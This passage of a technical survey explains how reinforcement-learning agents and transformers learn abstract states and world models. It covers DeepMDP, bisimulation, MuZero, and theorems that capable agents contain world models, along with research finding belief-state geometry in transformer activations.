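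A fourth test replaced the robot with a system administrator who keeps a ring of N machines running by rebooting one at a time. Machines fail more often when their neighbours are down. There are 2^N states, but the share of information needed for 99% of the best return fell as N grew, because the abstraction mostly tracked local patterns of failure. The detailed analysis covered up to seven machines, which gives 128 states and 8 actions. All these problems are small enough to list every state in a table, which isn't possible for a robot that sees the world through a camera.

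## How agents learn abstract states and plan with them

The methods in the last section start from a list of states, and a robot that sees through a camera doesn't have one. It has to learn an encoder φ, which turns each image into a short list of numbers called the code z, and a model that predicts how the code changes when the robot acts. Planning then runs in a loop:

1. The encoder turns the current image, often together with a memory of earlier ones, into a code.
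2. For each candidate sequence of actions, the model predicts the next code, then uses that prediction to predict the one after, and so on. This is called a rollout.
3. The planner scores each rollout, usually by adding up the discounted rewards the model predicts and an estimate of the value of the final code.
4. The robot takes the first action of the best sequence, receives a new image and starts again.

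Suppose the robot is at the left end of its corridor and earns 1 each time it stays at the dock. Of the 27 possible sequences of three actions, only "right, right, stay" earns anything, and its score is 0.9² = 0.81. A planner that searches only two steps ahead finds no reward, so it depends entirely on the estimated value of the final code. With ten steps there are 59,049 sequences, so planners usually sample some of them or extend only the promising ones. The Dreamer systems instead train a policy on rollouts.

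*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) judges world models by the quality of the decisions they make possible. By this standard, a model that produces blurred images can be better than one that produces sharp ones.

### What the training target makes the code keep

*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) is a conceptual survey with no experiments of its own. It sorts systems by what their codes must be sufficient for, such as predicting images, choosing actions or remembering hidden things. Its main claim is that extra information improves a code only if the code's task requires it. The table applies this idea to the corridor, where wall colour doesn't affect the reward.

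| What training compares | What the code needs to hold | Is wall colour kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt image with real image | Whatever fills many pixels | Yes |
| Predicted code with later code (V-JEPA 2) | Whatever is predictable | Usually |
| Predicted reward and next code with real ones (DeepMDP) | Whatever affects present and later rewards | Possibly |
| Distance between codes with difference in rewards and next states (DBC) | The same | No |
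| Predicted rewards and values with observed or estimated ones (MuZero) | Whatever affects value | Not necessarily |

Dreamer's code must hold enough information to rebuild the image as well as predict the reward. In *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021) argue that rebuilding the image is the wrong aim, because a code that allows perfect reconstruction has discarded nothing, while abstraction is meant to discard as much as possible.

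In practice the code is too small for a perfect copy, and the loss determines what it leaves out. A small hazard label might take up 0.2% of the image, so losing it barely affects the loss, and the code may then merge two parcels that need different handling. A television playing in the background might fill a quarter of the image, so the code may split one situation into thousands according to what is on the screen. Reconstruction has the advantage that every image provides a training signal, even if the robot has never earned a reward. Kim adds that reconstruction can help when a task depends on geometry.

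Joint-embedding prediction compares codes instead of pixels. In Meta's V-JEPA 2, one network encodes the visible part of a video and a second network predicts the codes of the hidden part. A slowly changing copy of the encoder supplies the correct codes, like the teacher in DINO. Training does little to make the codes record details that can't be predicted, such as how each leaf outside a window will flutter, but they usually keep details that are easy to predict, such as the colour of a wall.

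A planner can use such a model to reach a goal shown in a picture. It looks for actions whose predicted outcome has a code closest to the code of that picture. Meta trained a version of V-JEPA 2 further on recordings of robots, then used it to make robot arms pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in the recordings. This shows that the approach can work on real robots, at least for short tasks where the planner has a picture of the result.

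Kim warns that codes good for prediction are not necessarily good for planning. For example, the two sides of a warehouse shelf may look almost the same and have similar codes, even though a robot must drive the length of the aisle to get from one to the other. A planner that measures progress by the distance between codes would then stop on the wrong side. Kim therefore recommends testing these models by letting a robot act on their predictions, as well as by probing their codes or checking their forecasts.

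Learning from video alone has another limit. If the robot slows down on wet floors in every recording and never slides, a model could predict all the recordings correctly without learning what happens at full speed. Kim states the general result from the study of causation that predicting what happened isn't enough to determine what would have happened under a different action, unless the data include such actions or the designer adds further assumptions.

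### Predicting rewards and the next code

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, wanted a training target that suits neural networks and comes with guarantees like those for bisimulation. They use two losses. Where r̄ and P̄ are the model's reward and its probabilities for the next code, the losses for a state s and action a are

- reward loss: |r(s, a) − r̄(φ(s), a)|;
- transition loss: W(φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a)).

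Here φP is the distribution obtained by letting the real world produce the next state and then encoding it. W is the earth-moving distance from the last section, now measured between codes. Let L_R and L_P be the largest values of the two losses over all states and actions. For a policy that acts on the code, the value Q in the real world and the value Q̄ in the model satisfy

|Q(s, a) − Q̄(φ(s), a)| ≤ (L_R + γK·L_P) / (1 − γ),

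where K is a limit on how steeply the model's values change as the code changes.

Suppose the corridor's codes are 0 for left, 1 for middle and 2 for dock. Value changes most steeply for the action "stay", from 8.1 in the middle to 10 at the dock, so K = 1.9. If the model's rewards and next codes are each wrong by at most 0.01, the bound is (0.01 + 0.9 × 1.9 × 0.01)/0.1 ≈ 0.27, which is small enough to be useful when values are between 7 and 10.

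Gelada and colleagues also prove a result about merging. For any such policy and any two states s₁ and s₂,

|Q(s₁, a) − Q(s₂, a)| ≤ K·d(φ(s₁), φ(s₂)) + 2(L_R + γK·L_P)/(1 − γ),

where d is the distance between codes. If both losses are zero, two states with the same code have equal values, so the encoder has made no wrong merge. It may still have made wrong splits, because a code that includes wall colour can also bring both losses to zero.

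The guarantee depends on two conditions that are hard to meet in practice. First, values must change smoothly with the code. To ensure this, Gelada and colleagues assume that the distance between two nearby codes grows by at most a factor of 1/γ per step, which they call a relatively strong assumption. A robot at the top of a ramp violates it, because a few centimetres determine whether the robot stays put or rolls down. Second, L_R and L_P are maximum losses over all states, but a network trains on the average loss over the states it has visited. Gelada and colleagues prove a similar bound for average losses, but it limits only the average value error over the states a policy visits, so errors elsewhere can be large.

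In experiments, a DeepMDP recovered the simple structure behind complex images in an artificial environment. It also improved results on Atari video games, whose screens have 33,600 pixels, though the positions and velocities of three objects are enough to play Pong. In the Atari tests, the two losses served only as an extra training task for an agent that learned its actions without planning, so the improvement shows that the codes were useful but not that the model could plan.

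### Collapse and sparse reward

Without the reward loss, an encoder can trivially minimize the transition loss by outputting 0 for every image. The same encoder produces both the prediction's input and its target, so the next code is always 0 and perfectly predictable. This failure is called representation collapse, and it is the most extreme form of wrong merge.

Predicting rewards prevents collapse only once the robot has seen different rewards. Until the robot in the corridor first stays at the dock, every reward it has seen is 0, and a constant code fits its experience perfectly. After that, the reward loss pushes the dock's code away from the rest. Moving right from the middle now leads to the new code, but moving right from the left end doesn't, so the transition loss separates these two positions as well. This is partition refinement again, done through gradual changes to a network's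 weights. It can't begin before the first reward, and in many tasks the robot would almost never earn one by chance.

Allen and colleagues look for codes that can be learned without reward or reconstruction and that keep the Markov property, meaning that earlier history doesn't improve predictions made from the current code. They show how merging states can destroy this property with an example in which two states, x₁ and x₂, share the code B. One action takes the robot back to a state with code A from only one of the two. A robot that acts at random is in x₁ and x₂ equally often, so a model of the codes gives the return to A a probability of one half. But if the robot remembers that it has just arrived from A by a particular action, the probability is 1. The robot can also remain in B for any number of steps, so no fixed length of memory is always enough. The original states contained all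 the information needed to predict the return, and the encoder created the uncertainty by merging them.

Their training method adds two tasks. One network takes the codes of two consecutive images and predicts which action came between them. Another takes two codes and predicts whether the images were consecutive. A code that is the same for every image fails both tasks, so it can't be the solution. In a 6 by 6 grid that the agent observed only as images, codes trained this way without reward let the agent learn as well as it did from hand-designed states. On standard control tasks, Allen and colleagues combined the method with ordinary learning from rewards, and they report that it needed less experience than the best existing methods that learn from images.

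The second task has a weakness when a film plays in the background. Consecutive frames of the film look alike, so a network can use them to tell which images were consecutive, and training then favors a code that keeps information about the film.

### Matching distances, and matching values

Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, penalises wrong splits directly. For two states with codes z and z′ and rewards r and r′, it minimises

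(‖z − z′‖ − |r − r′| − γW)²,

where W is the distance between the model's predictions for the two next codes. Two images of the middle of the corridor, one with grey walls and one with blue, have equal rewards and lead to equivalent places. The loss therefore pulls their codes together, while DeepMDP would leave them where they were. Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on simulated robots with unrelated video playing in the background and reported that it learned to ignore the video.

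DBC is as vulnerable to sparse reward as DeepMDP, because if every reward is 0, every distance should be 0. It also measures distances under the robot's current policy, so, as Allen and colleagues point out, both the measure and the code have to change whenever the policy does. Full bisimulation avoids this by considering every action, but it keeps distinctions that matter only for actions the robot would never take.

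A model can discard even more and still give the right values. Grimm and colleagues call a model value equivalent to the real world, for a chosen set of policies π and value estimates v, if both give the same result for

r_π(s) + γ Σ P_π(s′ | s) v(s′),

where r_π and P_π are the rewards and transition probabilities when the robot follows π. The model can be wrong about everything else. DeepMind's MuZero, which plays board games and Atari games, is the best-known system of this type. Its model learns to predict rewards, values and the moves that its own search prefers, and training never checks whether its codes resemble future images.

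Such a model can give wrong values when the goal changes. Suppose a conveyor takes the robot to aisle A or aisle B with equal probability, and each aisle is worth 5. A model that always predicts A gives the conveyor the correct value, 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If the goal then changes so that B is worth 10 and A is worth nothing, the conveyor is still worth 4.5, but the model gives it a value of 0. The robot would have to relearn where the conveyor goes, even though it has ridden the conveyor many times.

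The same thing can happen when the goal stays fixed and the policy changes. If the robot always turned left in both aisles during training, the two aisles' values may have matched only because of that. A planner that considers turning right is then using the model to evaluate a policy that training never tested. This is a problem for planning, which is supposed to find better behaviour than what the robot already does.

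Kim describes a spectrum with systems that reconstruct every pixel at one end and MuZero near the other, and reports that systems built for control have tended to move towards MuZero's end. Codes near that end are efficient for one task, but they carry over to a new task only if it depends on the same distinctions. A code that predicts images can leave out distinctions that the task needs. For example, two parcels may look the same now and in every later image, although only one of them carries a fee for late delivery. A code that merges them predicts images just as well, but the robot can't use it to work out which parcel to deliver first.

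### Errors that grow over a rollout

Each step of a rollout starts from the previous prediction, so errors can accumulate. Suppose the model adds an error of at most ε at each step, and its dynamics multiply any existing error by at most L. Then the error after t steps satisfies

eₜ ≤ L·eₜ₋₁ + ε.

With ε = 0.1 and L = 0.5, the error never exceeds 0.2. After ten steps, it can reach 1.0 with L = 1 and 2.6 with L = 1.2. This is one reason robots usually take only the first action of a plan before capturing a new image. The new image removes the accumulated error, but not the harm from an action chosen using a bad forecast.

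Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Belief States for World Models*, trace part of the problem to models that can bypass their own encoded state. Many systems based on language models write a summary of the situation but still let the predictor read the full history. The predictor can then ignore the summary, so accurate predictions don't show whether the summary is good. In a rollout, the history of future steps doesn't exist yet, so the predictor loses information it relied on in training.

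Gao and colleagues' remedy is to hide the history from the predictor once the model has written its summary. If two histories produce the same summary but call for different predictions, the model must get at least one of them wrong, so prediction errors reveal wrong merges. They tested this on two sets of text-based games, TextWorld and ScienceWorld, where the player sees only descriptions of the current scene but the researchers can check the full state. Next-step accuracy stayed about the same, but summary quality improved by up to 57%, and the advantage in rollouts grew from 5% at one step to 80% at nine. They measured predictions rather than success at the games. They also note that hiding the history doesn't by itself make L less than 1, since L depends on the dynamics the model has learned.

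### A theorem about capable agents

All the systems so far have a component built to be a model, but many successful agents are model-free, which means they learn which action to take without being trained to predict its effects. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that such agents could be fully intelligent, because the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent that can achieve enough different goals must have learned to predict its environment anyway.

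Their goals are sequences of conditions, such as "reach the dock, then move left, then reach the middle", and an agent may also receive two or more sequences and succeed by completing any one of them. The depth n of a goal is the number of conditions in its longest sequence. An agent is competent if, for every goal up to depth n,

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(success of the best possible agent),

where δ is its failure rate relative to the best agent. The theorem further assumes that

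- there are finitely many states and at least two actions;
- the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the transition probabilities never change;
- the agent sees the full state and doesn't choose at random.

Then anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can work out an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

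The proof works by offering the agent bets. In the grey corridor with slipping wheels, moving right from the middle reaches the dock with probability 0.9. The robot is given a goal it can meet in two ways. If its first action is "stay", it must then try moving right from the middle ten times and reach the dock at most k times. If its first action is "left", it must reach the dock more than k times in ten tries. After that first action, it can't influence how often the wheels slip, so a competent robot has to choose the likelier option.

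For k = 8, "more than 8" has a probability of 0.74, so the best first action is "left". For k = 9, "more than 9" has a probability of only 0.35, so the best first action is "stay". The point where the robot switches shows that about nine tries in ten succeed. A robot in a corridor where the probability is 0.89 would switch at the same point, but with 100 tries, the first robot would switch at 90 and the second at 89. A less competent robot may choose wrongly when the two options are close, which makes the switch less sharp but still detectable.

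A goal with ten tries has depth 21. For P = 0.9, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.095 if the robot is perfect. With 100 tries, the same guarantee holds for a robot that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one. An agent therefore can't be even moderately good at very long goals of this kind without accurate information about its world. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. If the robot tips over once in a thousand moves, the error bound with 100 tries is three times the true probability, so the robot may never have learned that it can tip over.

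Richens and colleagues also prove that depth is essential. An agent that only has to bring about a condition in the next step can perform perfectly by always taking the action most likely to succeed, and its choices don't show how likely that action is to succeed.

The method was tested in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents violated the theorem's main assumption because they failed completely at some goals of every depth. Even so, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The method can therefore work outside the conditions of the proof, at least when there are few states.

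The theorem concerns the information in an agent's choices and doesn't show how the agent stores or uses it. A lookup table that lists the right first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues say they don't prove that the agent plans with its model. The conference version by Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) is titled *General agents need world models*, but "contain" describes the result better than "need".

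### How far the theorem extends

Several papers have since relaxed the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random, as long as δ is below ½. Above that limit, an agent could toss a coin between the two options and still achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, but its choices would reveal nothing about its world model.

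Cifuentes also proves a version for agents that can't see the full state. Such an agent can learn about the transitions between states even if they all look identical to it, because the goals still refer to the real states and there is no time limit. The agent makes its first choice and then wanders at random until it has completed the required tries, without knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could perform perfectly without knowing the underlying world, and that a penalty for slowness might also make the result false. We can therefore conclude little from this version about a robot that has to recognise for itself when it has finished a job.

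Requiring competence at every goal is also unrealistic. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any δ below 1, any imperfect agent that chooses actions based only on the current state will do worse than δ allows on some sufficiently deep goal. The original theorem still holds because it fixes a maximum depth, but no such agent's model is guaranteed to become exact as goals get longer. Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time. For example, an agent that does well on goals about a particular door must have accurate information about that door, even if it is wrong about the rest of the building. Their procedure takes the transition's true probability as an input, so it can be used to check an agent in a known environment but can't be used to learn about an unknown one.

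Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the worst case with an average over goals. For a bet where one side wins with probability ½ + m and the other with ½ − m, the relative loss from choosing wrongly with probability w is

δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

If one side wins 80% of the time, m is 0.3, and an agent that loses 15% must choose wrongly 20% of the time. A low average loss therefore limits how often the agent can be wrong about bets that aren't close. Nayebi stresses that the agent needs to make only the distinctions its goals test. A robot whose goals never depend on wall colour can merge the grey corridors with the blue ones and still be as competent as the theorem requires.

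Ordinary rewards test much less of an agent's world model than these bets do. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much an observer who knows nothing about an environment learns about it from the best policy for a single reward. With n states and m actions, the policy provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information, for almost every environment and a broad class of rewards. For six states and three actions, that is about 9.5 bits. Specifying the transition probabilities exactly would take infinitely many bits, since they are real numbers. An agent that acts optimally for one reward may therefore have only a rough model of its environment.

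*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) examines what an agent has to remember when it isn't told which environment it is in. Suppose two warehouses have identical junctions, but the dock is to the left in one and to the right in the other. A robot that does well in both must arrive at the junction with different memories in each. Suppose also that the robot always reaches the junction after two steps, loses at least 1 by turning the wrong way, and comes within 0.1 of the best possible value, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. Then the distributions of its memory at the junction in the two warehouses must differ by at least 0.75, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means that they never overlap.

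That memory could be a single bit recording which warehouse the robot is in, which is much less than a model of either building. Yamin and colleagues show that one can approximately recover the local transition probabilities from the memory only if it also holds enough information to predict the values of a rich set of test goals.

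## Grouping histories by the futures they predict

When a junction looks the same in two warehouses, a robot has to use its history to decide which way to turn. Histories rarely repeat exactly, so the robot has to group them, as it does images. It can safely merge two histories if and only if they predict the same futures. Researchers have used this rule to predict what a trained transformer's activations should look like.

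### Histories that allow the same continuations

The rule is simplest when every sequence is either allowed or forbidden. Suppose the robot starts at the left end of its three-position corridor, and a sequence of moves is allowed if the robot never drives into an end wall. After "right", the robot is in the middle. After "right, right, left", it is in the middle again, so any further sequence of moves is either allowed after both histories or forbidden after both. After "right, right", it is at the dock, and another "right" is forbidden, although the same move is allowed after "right" alone. That move is a distinguishing extension, a continuation that is allowed after exactly one of two histories.

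Two histories are equivalent if they have no distinguishing extension. The corridor has four classes of equivalent histories, one for each position and one for all the histories that have already hit a wall. A finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states that reads one symbol at a time and changes state by a fixed rule. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957, is that a finite automaton can recognise the allowed sequences exactly when the number of classes is finite, and that the smallest such automaton has one state per class.

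The classes can serve as states because equivalent histories stay equivalent when the same symbol follows both. If some continuation z distinguished xa from ya, then az would distinguish x from y, so x and y would not be equivalent. The automaton therefore needs to store only the class of the history, not the history itself. Combining two classes into one state is a wrong merge, because some continuation distinguishes them, and using two states for one class is a wrong split. Researchers also base measures of error in sequence models on this rule.

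Some sets of sequences need infinitely many classes. For example, three closing brackets balance a string of three opening brackets but not a string of four. Each number of unclosed brackets therefore has its own class, and no finite automaton can recognise the set of balanced strings.

### Histories that give the same probabilities

A history usually has many possible continuations, some more likely than others. Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, therefore treats two histories as equivalent if every possible future has the same probability after one as after the other. Each class of equivalent histories is a causal state.

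Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate the idea with a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. This is a hidden Markov model, which has hidden states and, at each step, emits a symbol and moves to a next state with fixed probabilities. Someone who sees only the symbols and starts in the middle of the sequence doesn't know which of the three states the process is in. The best they can do is keep a belief state η, a probability for each hidden state, and update it after each symbol x:

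new belief in state j = Σᵢ η(i) P(x, j | i) / P(x).

Here P(x, j | i) is the probability that the process emits x and moves to j when it is in state i, and P(x) is the total probability of seeing x under the current belief.

Suppose the observer starts with a belief of 1/3 in each state and sees a 1. It was either the fixed 1, with a weight of 1/3, or the random bit, with a weight of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1/2, gives a probability of 2/3 that the random bit is next and 1/3 that the fixed 0 is next. If the observer then sees another 1, that 1 must have been the random bit, so the fixed 0 is certain to follow.

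The same calculation gives the belief after any history:

| Symbols seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random bit is next | Probability that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every longer history leads to one of the last three rows, because the observer is certain of the state after at most three symbols. All possible histories therefore fall into seven classes. Only the three beliefs in which the observer is certain of the state keep recurring, and these correspond to the causal states.

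Three of the rows give the same prediction for the next symbol, but merging them would be a mistake. Suppose the histories "1, 0" and "0, 1" are both followed by a 1. The symbol after that is a random bit in the first case and certain to be 0 in the second. Grouping histories by the next symbol they predict is therefore too coarse, much as grouping states by their best action is too coarse for a planner.

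The example also shows that predicting a process can take more states than generating it. Three states are enough to produce the sequence, but an observer who joins partway through needs seven to predict it. For some other processes, the observer needs infinitely many.

### A fractal inside a transformer

The Mess3 process is one of these. It has three hidden states and emits three symbols, A, B and C. In one version, the hidden state stays the same at each step with probability 0.7 and changes to each of the other two with probability 0.15. The process then emits the symbol that matches its new state with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2. If an observer starts out considering the three states equally likely, seeing an A makes state A 60% likely. A second A raises this to 73%. If a B follows the first A instead, the probabilities are 32% for A, 51% for B and 17%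 for C. The observer never becomes certain, and new histories keep producing new beliefs.

A belief over three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with certainty about each state at a corner and equal belief in all three at the centre. Seeing an A moves every point in the triangle into a smaller, distorted triangle skewed towards corner A, and seeing a B or C does the same for its corner. The full set of beliefs is therefore a fractal, made up of three shrunken, distorted copies of itself, each of which contains three smaller copies, and so on.

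Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol of Mess3 and looked for this fractal in its residual stream, the list of activations it keeps for each token. Here the list had 64 numbers. For every input sequence, the researchers recorded the activations a, calculated the correct belief b, and used linear regression to find the matrix W and constant c that made

b ≈ Wa + c

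as accurate as possible. When they plotted the regression's outputs, the points closely reproduced the predicted fractal.

A regression on 64 numbers can produce a shape that isn't there, so the researchers ran several checks. They fitted the regression on 20% of the data, and it still recovered the fractal on the other 80%. They also shuffled the beliefs among the histories, which kept the fractal as a target but broke its connection to the inputs. The regression then put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training, becoming more accurate as the network's predictions improved.

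However, Mess3 can't show whether the network represents anything beyond the next symbol. In this process, each belief gives different probabilities for the next symbol, and a linear map connects beliefs to probabilities, so a network that stored only those probabilities would produce the same fractal.

The second process in the study distinguishes between these possibilities. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer needs 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues measured how far apart the network represented each pair of belief states. These distances matched the distances between the true beliefs well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between the next-symbol probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31). The network therefore distinguished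 many histories that it didn't need to distinguish to predict the next symbol.

The model spread the information that distinguishes these histories across its layers. The regression failed on each layer alone and succeeded only when the researchers joined the activations of all the layers. This is because the last layer can drop a difference that doesn't affect the next symbol.

Shai and colleagues explain why next-token prediction would preserve such differences. Two histories may give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for a later one, and the network is also trained to predict that later symbol. For a recurrent network, which carries a single summary forward and can't look back, this argument amounts to a proof that the summary must contain everything the past reveals about the future if the network is to predict as well as possible. A transformer can look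 back at earlier positions, so it could in principle recover a distinction when a later prediction depends on it. The researchers therefore treat the claim about transformers as a hypothesis that their results support.

Perfect prediction doesn't require a linear representation either. Someone has built by hand a transformer that predicts the second process perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly. The linear representation in trained networks is therefore an empirical finding about what training produces. The 2024 experiments also left open whether the network uses these beliefs to make its predictions.

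### How attention constrains the update

The belief update is recursive, because each new belief depends on the last one. A transformer doesn't work this way. Its attention layers process all positions in parallel, and each position receives a weighted sum of vectors from itself and earlier positions. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a single attention layer can do instead. It can start from the beliefs before any symbol and add a separate correction for each symbol seen:

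P(j) + Σₛ [ P(j | symbol at position s) − P(j) ],

where j is the current hidden state. In Mess3, the correction from a symbol n steps back shrinks by a factor of (1 − 3x)ⁿ, where x is the probability of changing to a particular other state. With x = 0.15, as in the version above, symbols 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps back count for 1, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17.

Adding separate corrections is close to the true update for short histories but overstates repeated evidence. After two As, it gives state A a probability of 75%, but the correct figure is 73%. After a long run of As, it gives 93%, but the correct figure levels off at 82%. The gap arises because an A is weaker evidence when the observer already expected one, and separate corrections don't account for that expectation.

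Piotrowski and colleagues found this approximation inside their trained networks. The attention weights depended almost entirely on distance and shrank at the predicted rate, and the vectors that attention moved between positions pointed towards the corners of a triangle. Right after the attention layer, the activations formed a fractal that matched the formula but differed in shape from the true one. The next part of the network, which works on each position separately, reshaped this fractal into the true one. The formula matched best when the probability of a matching symbol was between 0.2 and 0.6.

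For histories of a given length, the approximate beliefs are a weighted sum of the symbols, so a linear probe could recover them from the raw input without any network. The final correction is better evidence that the network has computed something, because a weighted sum can't produce it.

The formula also predicts when a network needs more than one attention head, which is one of several copies of the attention mechanism that work side by side. If x is 0.45, the process stays in its current state only 10% of the time, and 1 − 3x is −0.35. An A one step back is therefore evidence against state A, and an A two steps back is weak evidence for it. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't switch between evidence for and evidence against. Networks with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse. When the researchers added a second head, the two heads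 used opposite vectors, one for the positive corrections and one for the negative ones.

Longer training makes the beliefs more accurate, but perhaps not indefinitely. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 small transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps each. The error of a linear probe for the beliefs fell steadily, roughly as a power law, and so did the gap between the network's prediction loss and the best possible loss. In one run of 100 million steps, the probe's error later rose again and began to level off. One explanation is that a network of limited size can't represent the exact beliefs, and may have passed close to them while approaching slightly different values. The study varied only the length of training, not the size of the network, and although better beliefs correlated with better predictions, it doesn't show that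 one causes the other.

### Storing separate beliefs about separate things

A belief state quickly becomes too large to store when the world has several parts. Suppose two robots each have three possible positions. There are nine combinations, and since their probabilities add up to 1, a full belief takes eight numbers. If the robots move independently, the observer can store a separate belief for each, which takes only two numbers per robot, or four in total.

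Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (*Transformers learn factored representations*, 2026) tested whether a transformer learns one joint belief about several processes or a separate belief about each. They ran five processes in parallel, three of them versions of Mess3, and combined the five outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens. The training data did not indicate that a token had five parts. A joint belief would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would vary in only 5 × 2 = 10.

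At the start of training, it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95% of the variation in the activations. By the end, it took 11, compared with 135 for the joint beliefs. Each process had its own set of directions in the activations, nearly at right angles to the others. Wider networks also learned to represent the processes separately, even though they had room for all 242 dimensions of the joint beliefs.

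Storing a separate belief about each part of a system loses information when the parts are correlated. Suppose one observer knows that the two robots are either both at the left end or both at the dock, with equal probability. Another observer thinks each robot is equally likely to be at either end, independently of the other. Both observers have the same beliefs about each robot on its own, but seeing one robot at the dock tells only the first observer where the other robot is. A network that stores only the separate beliefs therefore wrongly merges the two cases.

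To see whether transformers would make this mistake, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones. This noise links the five beliefs, because a token that fits the network's predictions for four of the processes is probably genuine and should count for more in the belief about the fifth. At every noise level, the networks' representations first shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but gradually gained dimensions and recovered the lost information when there was more. The early shrinkage reflects an inductive bias, a tendency to settle on one kind of solution before the data have ruled out the others.

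The experiment provides less evidence about predictions beyond the next token. In these processes, the belief about each part corresponds exactly to the probabilities of that part's next output, so the results can't distinguish full beliefs from next-token predictions.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, extended the idea to agents, meaning processes that influence each other. Each agent has a hidden memory, receives the other's output as its input and responds at random according to fixed probabilities. They prove that if an observer sees every output and starts with independent beliefs about the agents, those beliefs stay independent. This is because the agents affect each other only through outputs the observer has seen, so nothing hidden links their memories.

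In a transformer trained on two such agents, linear probes recovered the beliefs about each one with an R² of at least 0.992. To test whether the network used these beliefs, the researchers replaced the part of the activations that held the belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence. The network's prediction moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied. This is evidence that the network used the beliefs, which the 2024 study lacked, but the method didn't work for every pair of agents the researchers tried.

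They also arranged two to five agents in a ring, with each passing messages to the next. With five agents, a full joint belief can vary in 59,048 dimensions, and separate beliefs can vary in 40. In practice, 124 dimensions would cover 95% of the variation in the joint beliefs. With three or more agents, the networks came within one dimension of the much smaller number needed for separate beliefs.

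Hiding one agent's messages simplifies the data but can make the belief state larger. The observer must infer the missing messages from the other agent's replies, which links the beliefs about the two agents. In one set of processes, the correct belief grew from 8 dimensions to about 22 when the researchers hid either agent's outputs. The trained networks needed 16 dimensions on average with all outputs visible and 27 with some hidden.

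Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two output streams can be described as two agents in a loop, so finding separate beliefs doesn't prove that separate agents produced the data. They leave open which description a network will use when several are possible.

### Looking for beliefs about natural text

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the process, so they could calculate the correct belief for every history. They can't do this for natural text. Its hidden states might include the topic, the writer's intentions or who is speaking, but nobody has a complete list of them or knows the probabilities. Shai and colleagues (2024) point out that a full belief over such states would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a language model could hold only a compressed version.

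Levinson (2026, *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*) searched for such beliefs in Gemma-2-9B, an open Google language model with about nine billion weights. He started with 16,384 features found in one layer by a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting activations into simpler parts. He grouped features with similar output directions, then looked for groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or a tetrahedron, as beliefs over three or four states would. This gave 13 candidates.

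A triangle can appear even if the model doesn't represent a belief. For example, three features that respond to first-person, second-person and third-person text respectively could together cover a triangle even if each passage activated only one of them and the model never represented a mixture. Levinson calls this a tiling artefact. To rule it out, he tested whether a point's position in the triangle predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature in the group did. He ran the test separately on points near the corners and in the interior.

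Five of the 13 groups passed at least one of the two tests, and two passed both. For comparison, Levinson formed groups of features at random. Three of these passed the same geometric screening, but none of the three passed either test. With only three groups, there would be a 23% chance of this even if random groups passed as often as the candidates did. It also takes at least two numbers to describe a position in a triangle, and two numbers can predict better than one simply because they combine several features. Levinson raises this possibility for the group with the strongest result.

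He also moved the model's activations towards a chosen corner and checked whether the text changed to match. The clearest case was a group whose corners seemed to stand for third, first and second person. It had the highest steering score, 0.42, but one of the random groups reached 0.36. The second-person corner was hard to identify even in unchanged text, and the group had passed the prediction test only near the corners.

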